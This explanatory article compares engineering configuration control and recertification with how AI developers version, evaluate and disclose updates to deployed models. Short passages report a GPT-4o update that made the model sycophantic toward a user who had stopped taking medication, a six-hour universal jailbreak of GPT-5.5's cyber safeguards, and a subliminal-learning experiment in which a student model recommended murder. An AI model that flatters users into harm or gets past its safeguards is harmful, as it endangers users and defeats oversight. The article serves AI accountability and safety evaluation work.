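# Configuration control and recertification after change, compared with continual AI model updates

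## What configuration control is and what makes up a deployed AI model

Configuration control is how an organisation proposes, assesses, approves or refuses, and records changes to an approved system. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, chemical plants and medical device companies all practise it. In these industries, approval covers a specified design, and a maker who changes the design must show that the approval still holds or obtain a new one. Control is looser for the AI models behind chat assistants and coding agents. A developer trains a model, tests it, publishes a safety evaluation and releases it, then often keeps changing it while people are using it.

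Configuration control matters because a test result describes a particular configuration. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with making a poison. That figure describes one version of the model under one set of instructions and settings. If the developer then retrains the model slightly, the figure remains true of the old version and may be a good guide to the new one. But someone has to show that the change could not have affected refusals, or affected them too little to matter. Otherwise, the laboratory has to run the test again.

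### The four activities

In engineering, a baseline is the exact, recorded version of a system to which an approval or a body of test evidence applies. Configuration control protects the baseline and is part of a wider discipline called configuration management. *Quality management* (2017), the international guideline known as ISO 10007, starts with planning and then divides the work into four activities: configuration identification, change control, configuration status accounting and configuration audit. NASA's systems engineering handbook follows the American standard EIA-649 and has nearly the same list under slightly different names.

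Suppose a company that makes hot-water pumps wants to change the rubber in the shaft seal. It has already done identification, which means choosing which parts to control, giving each a unique identifier and writing down the approved characteristics. The pump on sale is revision C, its drawing specifies a certain rubber, and a test report shows that revision C ran for 2,000 hours at 90°C without leaking.

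Under change control, when a purchasing department finds a cheaper rubber, someone writes a proposal to use it, an engineer works out what the new material could affect, and a person with the authority to decide accepts or rejects the proposal. Under ISO 10007, before approving the change, that person should verify that it is necessary, that its consequences are acceptable, that the proposer has documented and categorised it properly, and that the plan for carrying it out is satisfactory.

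Status accounting is the running record of all this. It shows, for example, that revision C is current, that revision D is approved but not yet in production, and that 400 pumps in service still have the old seal. An audit then checks the record against the actual product. An inspector opens a pump, compares the seal with the drawing, and checks that the test results confirm the performance the company promised.

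Identification is a prerequisite for the other three activities, according to a US Department of Defense handbook that NASA quotes in its software guidance. For example, nobody can work out what a new rubber would alter in the pump unless someone recorded which rubber was used in revision C.

The requirement to categorise a change is important, though easy to overlook. NASA counts a change as major if it has a significant impact, for instance if it affects safety, cost, the baseline specification or compatibility with other products, or forces the agency to refit products already delivered. A minor change corrects or modifies documents or processes and leaves the parts interchangeable. Correcting a spelling on the pump's drawing is a minor change. The new rubber is a major change if it lowers the temperature the seal can stand, so someone has to find out whether it does before choosing the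 category.

### The Flixborough bypass

Chemical engineers' standard example of a change that went through none of this comes from the Nypro works at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in England. An explosion destroyed the works on 1 June 1974, killing 28 people on the site and injuring 36. The works made a raw material for nylon, and one section passed cyclohexane, a liquid comparable with petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and nearly nine times atmospheric pressure.

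The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, describes how the change came about. On the evening of 27 March staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and the next morning the plant manager saw a crack about six feet long. Those at a meeting that day decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. The Court found that none of them thought the connection was "anything other than a routine plumbing job". The works engineer had left early that year and had not been replaced, so the site had no mechanical engineer with the standing to object.

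The openings were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Since the two reactors stood at different heights, the pipe needed a dog-leg shape, with flexible bellows at each end. The engineers calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind would hold the pressure. They did no calculations for the bent shape, which put a sideways force on the bellows that they were not designed to bear. The engineers did not consult the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, made no drawing except in chalk on the workshop floor, and did not pressure-test the assembly before fitting it. They finished building it by the evening of 29 March, lifted out the cracked reactor in the early hours of the next day, and then fitted the assembly.

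The bypass then held for about two months. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* summarises calculations made for the inquiry, which showed that the bypass could withstand normal operation but that its bellows would very probably fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the 11 bar at which the plant's relief valves opened. At least one technician used to let the pressure climb a little above its working level during start-up and then vent it. The Department of Employment report stresses that this was not dangerous in the original plant, because the relief valves would open before the pressure became serious. Nobody changed the valves in March 1974, but the bypass removed the protection they gave, because the plant now had a part that would break before they opened.

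Some doubt remains about what caused the bypass to rupture. A summary by the UK's safety regulator, HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, says a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe may have caused it. The Court had examined at length a theory that the 8-inch pipe failed first, and rejected it because it required a long succession of mostly improbable events. On either account, the cyclohexane escaped through the bypass. The Court considered the plant well designed and well built, and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that engineers design, construct, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant.

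Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a companion article on the management of change, traces the crack to an earlier change that nobody had treated as a change. Staff had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor. The water contained a nitrate-rich additive, and the nitrates corroded the steel until it cracked. Mundy is not certain that a formal review would have caught this, since it would have needed a chemist familiar with the water and an engineer familiar with the metal to work together.

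### The deployed stack

The parts of an AI model are less obvious than those of a pump, since the user sends text to a named model and gets text back. Together, the parts form the deployed stack, which is everything that shapes a served model's behaviour. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes made after release into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer.

The model layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, or further training of a trained model, changes them. So does quantisation, which stores the numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run. The system layer is the software and text around the weights, including standing instructions, filters and tools. At the surface layer, a model with the same name may behave differently in a chat app and in the API, the interface through which other companies' programs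 call it. The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Part of the stack | What it does | Who can change it | How soon a change can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the model's output | The developer; for openly released weights, anyone who downloads them | Hours to weeks |
| Numerical precision and serving software | Run the weights on the hardware | The developer, or a company that hosts the model | Hours to days |
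| System prompt | Gives the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message | The developer in its own app; a business in a product it builds on the model | Minutes |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers for forbidden content | The developer or the host | Minutes for a new threshold, days for a retrained classifier |
| Tools, retrieval and scaffold | Let the model search, look up documents, run code or work in repeated steps | The developer, the business, sometimes the user | Minutes to days |
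| Routing and computing budget | Decide which model answers and how long it reasons | The developer or the host, sometimes the user | Minutes, or from one request to the next |

A customer who switches hosting companies can get a different stack under the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service turns on content filtering by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also found two hosts serving the same openly released OpenAI model, one of which disclosed a compressed number format while the other disclosed nothing about precision.

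Even a setting can change a model's test results. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a benchmarking firm's account of a new Google model, reports that the model scored 33.4% on a visual reasoning test at its second-highest level of reasoning effort and 28.0% at the highest. Its predecessor scored 28.4% at the second-highest level, so changing the setting made about as much difference as changing the model. One benchmark is thin evidence, but a reader who saw either score without its setting would not know which configuration produced it.

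According to Abraham and Bucknall, current governance obligations apply mainly to the weights, while many of the changes happen in the system layer. It is hard for outsiders to establish how many changes happen there. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary API access, and no provider in their sample let outsiders inspect its production system prompts or see how it routed requests.

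### The pace of change

Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, dates the release of Argon to 30 September, Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) records that a selected group of users had Carbon by 28 October. Neon then replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Earlier in the year, Fortune had reported on a pace about half as fast in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

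These were separate models with separate names, and an engineer would call each a new product with a new baseline. Such releases are easy to see, but a model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under the single identifier deepseek-chat, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers to programmers.

Updates to existing models are far more numerous than new models. The Future Society, a policy organisation, analysed 143 changelogs that five developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. Its article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment, and that 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The 61.1% figure is based on the type of update, not measured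 harm, and the article's examples of updates that call for a full risk assessment include the launch of an iPhone app. Still, it suggests that a developer who screened every update would have had to look closely at more than half of them.

### An example update

Suppose a developer runs a public assistant and has published a safety evaluation of it. Users find the assistant cold. For the next release, the developer briefly fine-tunes the model to make it friendlier, rewrites its system prompt, and adds a tool that lets it run code.

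The fine-tuning changes the weights, though the developer wants only a change of tone. The new system prompt doesn't change the weights and takes minutes to deploy. The tool doesn't change them either, but it lets an assistant that could only write programs run them, and the old evaluation may not have tested for that. All of these changes can look routine. OpenAI once had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* repeats a reported exchange in which the model congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication.

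Engineers do change approved designs, so it would be unfair to hold the assistant's developer to a standard of never changing one. Chemical plants change often. In good practice there, as Mundy describes it, more senior managers approve riskier changes, temporary changes have due dates, and an emergency route allows a quick decision followed by a fuller assessment. He also warns that a slow procedure delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it. US nuclear operators make some changes without asking the regulator first, under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a plan for later changes to it, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

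AI developers also sort their changes to some extent. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but they found no clear behavioural threshold in the governance frameworks they reviewed for when a change counts as "material" or "substantial". AI development therefore differs from configuration control in how people sort changes and what they must show to justify the sorting. For the friendlier assistant, the questions are who decides whether the release is major, by what written criterion, and with what evidence that the published evaluation still describes it.

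## Fixing the baseline so that the tested model is the served model

Deciding whether an old evaluation still applies to the friendlier assistant requires knowing which version the evaluators tested and which version users now get. Engineers find this out for a physical product by fixing a baseline and comparing the product with it.

### How engineers fix and check a baseline

To fix a baseline, engineers divide the product into configuration items. In a procedure for its software verification programme, NASA (2015) defines an item as the components that make up one discrete element of the product, and lists the items and their documents for each baseline. In the hot-water pump, the shaft seal might be one item and the motor another. Each has a part number and a revision letter, which are recorded in the pump's parts list. If the seal's rubber changes, both the seal and the pump get a new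 revision letter.

Engineers audit the finished product in two ways. *CM.SP 3.2 Perform Configuration Audits*, a guide from the consultancy wibas, defines the functional configuration audit as a check of the product's performance and the physical configuration audit as a check that the product matches its documents. A pump could pass one audit and fail the other. If a fitter used the cheaper rubber without approval, the pump might still run for 2,000 hours without leaking, and only the physical audit would find the wrong seal. If the drawing specified a poor seal, the pump could pass the physical audit and still leak.

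The laboratory tested a single revision C pump. The company can apply that test report to thousands of other pumps because someone has checked, in the physical audit, that they are revision C too.

Software engineers do much the same. Under NASA's software handbook, auditors confirm that the delivered version is the one in the version description document. In the handbook's example of a flight control system, auditors check the software before engineers combine it with the hardware. They confirm that the software under test matches the baseline design and that every change since the previous baseline has been documented and approved. *SWE-084*, the handbook's guidance on these audits, requires them for every release, though they can be less formal for interim internal releases.

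### A baseline for each part of the stack

Weights are the easiest part of an AI model to fix in a baseline because they are a file. A developer can compute a content hash, a short string calculated from everything in the file, which will almost certainly change if even one number in the weights does. The rest of the deployed stack needs its own entries in the baseline, and outsiders can see few of them.

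| Part of the stack | What a full baseline would record | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the file | A model name or identifier that the provider supplies |
| Numerical precision and serving software | The number format and software version | Usually nothing |
| System prompt | The exact text | The customer's own prompt, but not the provider's |
| Classifiers | The version and threshold of each filter | General descriptions |
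| Tools, retrieval and scaffold | Each tool and its version, and the documents the model can search | A list of supported tools |
| Routing and computing budget | The routing rules and reasoning setting | The setting the customer chose |

A baseline record is only useful if the weights stay fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that would keep learning while they serve users. Evaluators currently test frozen weights, so a model that kept learning would need a new baseline each time it learned something.

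### Families, aliases and snapshots

Most users know a model by the name of its family, a product line such as "GPT-5" that includes several models and versions. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. An evaluation of "GPT-5" could describe any of several snapshots, and a customer who calls an alias may get a different snapshot next month.

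It is often hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation, and it says it is a common misconception that the new undated names switch to newer snapshots. OpenAI also has undated snapshots. Its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists gpt-6-astra as that model's only snapshot, while gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

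Some aliases move to new models often. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes Gemini aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has entries for chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. None of these entries identifies the underlying snapshot or describes how its behaviour differs from the last one, though each recommends a model other than chat-latest for production use.

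Customers have had trouble keeping track of model aliases. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. Another user replied with a home-made list of aliases and their current targets, but it did not give the date. In *Clarification needed*, a customer notified that OpenAI would shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 could not tell whether the notice also covered the gpt-5-mini alias or the whole family.

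Sampling settings cannot replace a model snapshot. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable word. A fixed seed keeps the random choice but repeats the same random numbers on each run. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings can reduce variation within one snapshot but do not guarantee that the provider is still serving that snapshot.

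Identical answers are also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. Suppose that, for a harmful request, the old snapshot gives a 95% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 5% to a word that begins to comply, and an update changes these figures to 60% and 40%. At temperature zero, both versions refuse every time, so the tester sees no change. With ordinary sampling, the new version starts to comply in 40% of attempts instead of 5%. Researchers have therefore built separate methods for detecting changes from outside.

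### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard to measure how well outsiders can follow the chain of custody, which is a checkable link from a published evaluation to the exact model version that users get. They scored nine developers with public APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four more questions applied to seven hosting services: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

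One person scored all the providers and collected more than 270 rows of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not rescore the providers, so the study does not measure how often two raters would agree.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The total combines things as different as how much notice a provider gives before retiring a model and whether its safety tests name a version, so the individual answers are more useful for judging the chain of custody.

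| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
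| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated model by a fixed identifier that customers can call | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders link an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Names the dated snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Release notes cover launches and prices better than model behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall give inconsistent counts, three and four, of the providers that document behaviour changes in an existing version. The zeros in the table are more reliable than the total scores, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every provider had scored zero. They also argue that a lack of safety testing does not explain the zeros, since most providers publish a good deal of it.

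For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, its safety report for the model, gave results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but did not identify which dated snapshot had produced them. Customers could call gpt-5-2025-08-07 through the API, but an auditor could not establish from the card that the published scores came from that snapshot.

Anthropic came closest to ensuring that the model it tested was the model it served. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do, but that score may come from a snapshot that was never released.

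Even when an evaluation names a snapshot, outsiders have to trust that the provider served it, because the provider also fills in the model name in the API's response. Replicate had the strongest identifier in the sample. It labels each deployment with a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and check later that it hasn't changed. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it reports. Together AI was the only host to disclose the number format for each model. These two hosts show that at least some of the missing information is practical to provide.

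Outsiders who test a model may break their contract. Cohere's terms explicitly ban benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legally protecting good-faith testing and specifying which events should trigger disclosure and re-evaluation.

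Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard measures only what providers make public. A provider might keep an exact internal record of every deployment and still score badly, so they warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. They also had trouble checking Meta's API, which for parts of the study was open only as a preview or through a waiting list.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a second audit, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reached a similar result. It covers seven developers and six hosts, and found none whose public documentation met its full chain-of-custody criterion. That criterion includes giving the evaluated model a version, identifying the served version in the API, and stating clearly when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows an earlier safety claim. Both audits relied on public documentation, so the companies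 may keep better records internally.

The ICML audit also included four small experiments, or probes, on deployed models. One measured replies that steer away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated deterministic tests over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four respects, but the researchers could not cleanly attribute the differences to a cause. For example, a model can answer differently in two languages without a change of version, so different answers do not prove that someone has updated the model.

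A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *the name is not the model*, reports different refusals from two routes with the same model name and version string. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to different hosts. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged system prompt. It was unclear whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had supplied it.

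### When evaluators tested a different version

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta had entered a different version on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's launch announcement, which credited Maverick with outstanding performance for its cost and reported that "an experimental chat version" scored 1417 on the site. Willison also quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference.

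LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews reports that the unmodified Maverick did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not point out that the result came from a different model from the one people could download.

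Outside safety testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, according to its post archived by Longterm Wiki. Testing an earlier version is hard to avoid if the tests must finish before launch, because the developer would otherwise have to hold back a finished model while outsiders examined it.

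OpenAI disclosed such a difference for its earlier o1 model. *Scope of testing*, a repost from o1's system card, lists a near-final checkpoint and a release checkpoint. OpenAI trained the model further between the two to improve formatting and instruction following, and judged that its earlier tests for frontier risks still applied. It also warned that production scores might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

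A more serious case came in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute a "representative launch checkpoint" and another checkpoint that refused fewer cyber requests. When the institute tested the safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden material for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The institute's own account agrees, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

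Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI did report that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with external testers. But that result covers the attacks found in those campaigns, so it doesn't show whether the institute's attack, or a variation on it, still worked. The institute had functional test results for an earlier configuration, but no equivalent of a physical audit for the one OpenAI released.

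The same system card shows other differences between what OpenAI tested and what it sold. OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more computing in parallel. It tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risks or safeguards. For older models, OpenAI reports scores from their latest versions and warns that these may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. The old and new cards may therefore list different scores under the same model name.

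Some mismatches are deliberate. OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content without counting the filters around it, and expected lower rates in production. Such a result can be a useful upper estimate if readers know the filters were left out.

### What pinned snapshots offer and what providers keep private

Pinned snapshots are valuable to a business that has tested its product on a particular model. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and releases each new version under a new ID. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, snapshots with the same date are identical across platforms, so a customer who moves to another cloud service should get the same model. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic recommended specific versions for production because it typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release.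 Providers eventually retire snapshots, but OpenAI emails affected customers first.

A served model's behaviour can change even when its name or weights stay the same. Anthropic states that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay fixed, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image processing and announced the fix in its changelog, but kept the model's name. An evaluation of GPT-5.4's image handling from early March therefore describes a slightly different system from the one customers had at the end of the month.

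Providers have a good reason not to freeze everything. GPT-5.5's rules on when to ask for confirmation during computer use are in the system message, partly so that OpenAI can change them quickly if it finds a problem. If OpenAI froze classifiers along with weights, customers on an old snapshot would keep the old classifiers even after someone had found a way past them.

A provider has reasons to keep its classifiers and system prompts private. An attacker who knew the details of a classifier could search for harmful requests that score just below its threshold, and a competitor could copy a published system prompt. The provider could still disclose which versions it is running by giving each prompt and classifier a version number and including those numbers in both the safety evaluation and the API's responses. Outsiders could then tell when something had changed without seeing its contents.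 To confirm that the numbers were true, they would need further checks, such as signed weights or a trusted inspector with access to the running system.

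## Recording what changed and where a model came from

Configuration status accounting keeps the record of a system up to date as the system changes. AI models also need a record of their training, because nobody can tell from the finished weights what data or which earlier model produced them.

### The status record

Suppose a customer reports a leak in one of the company's hot-water pumps, serial number 2217. The drawing for revision C shows which seal the pump should have (the as-designed configuration). The factory's record for number 2217 shows which seal the fitter installed (as-built), which may differ if the right part had run out. The service log shows which seal a mechanic put in two years later (as-maintained). An engineer who checked only the drawing might investigate the wrong seal.

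Buyers often require such records by contract. Boeing asks suppliers for an as-built list that gives each part's number, its serial or lot number where it has one, and the revision letter of its drawing. Suppliers that build to Boeing's design must also identify any differences from it. A US defence data requirement, summarised in PPI's *Configuration Status Accounting Information*, covers the parts in each serial-numbered product, both as delivered and as later changed by maintenance.

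The status record also lists approved exceptions. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, a waiver (documented permission to miss a requirement) does not change the baseline. If the pump company allowed a substitute seal in 30 pumps, the drawing would stay at revision C, and only the status record would show that those 30 were different.

According to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US Department of Defense handbook, users should be able to look up the configuration of any serial number as designed, built, delivered or modified, and the version of any software delivered, modified or tested as of any date. NASA's guidance on software status accounting, *SWE-083*, adds questions about faults and differences between versions. The table applies similar questions to the pump and to an AI assistant.

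| Question about a given date | Pump | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What was the approved version? | Revision C, with its drawing and parts list | The weights' hash, the system prompt, the classifier versions and the tools |
| What was in use, and where? | The seal in each serial number | The snapshot and classifiers behind each app, region and API name |
| Which changes were pending? | Revision D, approved but not in production | A new system prompt, approved but live in only one region |
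| Which version did the tests cover? | Revision C, for 2,000 hours at 90°C | The exact stack used in each evaluation |
| Which versions does a known fault affect? | Every pump with a seal from the faulty batch | Every snapshot trained on the faulty dataset, and every model derived from one |

Copies of a weights file are identical, so an AI developer doesn't have the pump maker's problem of fitters who install the wrong part. But an update may reach different regions on different days, and customers who pinned an older snapshot won't get it at all. An engineer may also loosen a classifier's threshold to stop it blocking harmless requests. Unless someone records that change, the as-maintained stack will no longer match the approved one.

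NASA gives examples of problems caused by outdated or incomplete records. On one mission, developers tested an old version of the software that lacked critical fixes because nobody had updated the status records. On another project, the team had not listed the instruments' calibration files as configuration items, so nobody tracked them, and an incorrect file produced erroneous data. An AI developer could make the same mistake by tracking a model's weights but not its system prompt.

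Keeping the record also takes work. NASA describes a small team that copied a larger programme's procedure, found it too burdensome and missed critical updates. For small projects, NASA recommends a spreadsheet that lists each item's version, status, last update, responsible person and related change request, with automatic version histories where possible. AI developers who often change a model would have good reason to automate the record, since NASA found that manual entries became inconsistent.

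### Safety analysis reports at nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant's licensing basis is the set of requirements, commitments and safety analyses on which the regulator bases its permission to operate. The main document is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, sets its operating limits and analyses its safety. Since 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required operators to keep this report up to date under the rule 10 CFR 50.71(e). Operators must submit an update every year or within six months of each refuelling outage, and never more than 24 months apart, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an inquiry by the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The update covers changes to the plant and its procedures, and the safety analyses that supported those changes.

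Operators must also record the changes they make without asking the NRC first. Under paragraph (d) of 10 CFR 50.59, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, they must explain in writing why each change needed no licence amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. They must keep records of plant changes until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years.

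When an operator evaluates a new proposal, the rule also treats the safety analysis report as including the changes evaluated since the last submission. The operator therefore can't judge the proposal against a description of the plant that is two years out of date.

Inspections by the NRC and operators in 1996 and 1997 found numerous discrepancies between the updated reports and the plants, and new guidance followed in 1999. The Inspector General later found that the NRC often failed to check the updates on time. NRC project managers were supposed to review each update within 90 days, and a review took an estimated eight hours or so, according to their handbook. Of the 21 updates that two NRC branches received between April 2010 and March 2014, the managers reviewed 5 within 90 days, 7 between 90 days and a year, and 9 after more than a year.

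Only 2 of the 21 reviews referred to changes made under 50.59, although the managers had instructions to consider these changes. One manager thought another headquarters group checked them, while a second believed regional inspectors were responsible for them.

The Inspector General had opened the inquiry because of San Onofre, a California plant that closed after tubes in its new steam generators wore out early. Its operator submitted six updates between 2001 and 2011, but the NRC could document only two reviews. The manager who did the second, in 2012, said that someone reviewing such a long period would probably miss changes, because "the change bars roll off" from one revision to the next. Change bars are marks in the margin that show what is new.

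A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the investigators that his staff had compared San Onofre's original safety report with the updated one and found that the updated report left out many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. He said that when the operator replaced the generators, it compared the new ones with the old ones as they stood just before the replacement. This is one former official's account, and 21 updates are a small sample, but the NRC's own files confirm the missing reviews.

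NRC managers disagreed about how much the reviews mattered. A former director called them a bookkeeping exercise, because NRC staff had already done the technical review when they approved a licence amendment. But this argument doesn't apply to changes made under 50.59, which the staff had not approved in advance. A deputy executive director thought the reviews were critical for knowing whether a plant complied with its licensing basis.

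An AI developer could repeat the operator's mistake by comparing each update only with the previous version. Each of twenty fine-tuning runs might look harmless in that comparison, yet the final model could behave quite differently from the one described in the safety evaluation. To notice this, the developer needs a record of the original baseline and of every change since.

### A training provenance record

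An inspector can measure a steel part and compare it with its drawing. But nobody can measure a model's weights and read off which conversations trained it, so the developer has to record that during training. A training provenance record would identify:

- the parent checkpoint, meaning the weights from which training started
- each dataset's version, hash and source, including any model that wrote part of it
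- the training code and settings, such as the number of passes through the data
- any reward model, which is a separate model that scores answers and so influences what the new model learns
- any adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer can train while leaving the rest unchanged
- the evaluation runs, with the stack that each one tested
- the people who approved the data, the training run and the release.

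For the friendlier assistant, the record might look like this, with invented names and numbers.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| New version | Assistant 4.2, weights hash beginning 9b41 |
| Parent checkpoint | Assistant 4.1, weights hash beginning 7c1e, with its own record |
| Dataset | friendly-chat version 3, hash beginning e05a: 2,000 conversations written by people and 10,000 written by Assistant 4.1 under a prompt asking for warmth |
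| Training code and settings | Code revision 58d2, two passes through the data, random seed 17 |
| Reward model | warmth-scorer version 2, used to choose the warmest of four drafts for each model-written conversation |
| Adapter | Hash beginning a7d6, merged into the weights after training |
| Other changes in the release | System prompt 18 replaces 17; code-running tool added |
| Evaluation runs | Refusals: 98 of 100, on weights 7c1e with prompt 17 and no code tool. Friendliness: passed, on weights 9b41 with prompt 18 and no code tool |
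| Approvals | Data and training run approved by the head of post-training; release approval pending |

The person approving the release can see that the refusal result came from testing the old weights with the old prompt, in an assistant that couldn't run code. Nobody has tested refusals in version 4.2, or tested either version with the new tool. If someone later finds a fault in the friendly-chat dataset, the developer can also search for every model trained on it.

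The entry about who wrote the conversations is useful because experiments on subliminal learning show that the source can matter even after a filter removes anything objectionable. If Assistant 4.1 wrote the conversations, a developer might reasonably but wrongly suppose that only the text left after filtering mattered.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in a study first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had this "teacher" generate sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls from the sequences, then used them to fine-tune a "student" that started as the same model. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*,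 the student chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained by a neutral teacher.

The filter was fairly strict. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that it removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that Cloud's team trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud's team also found that traits transferred through computer code and written reasoning, and that some of these traits were harmful. In one experiment, a student recommended murder to a user who had had enough of their husband.

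In Cloud's experiments, the teacher passed the trait to the student mainly when both started from the same model. The team gave a mathematical reason. If both start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own training objective.

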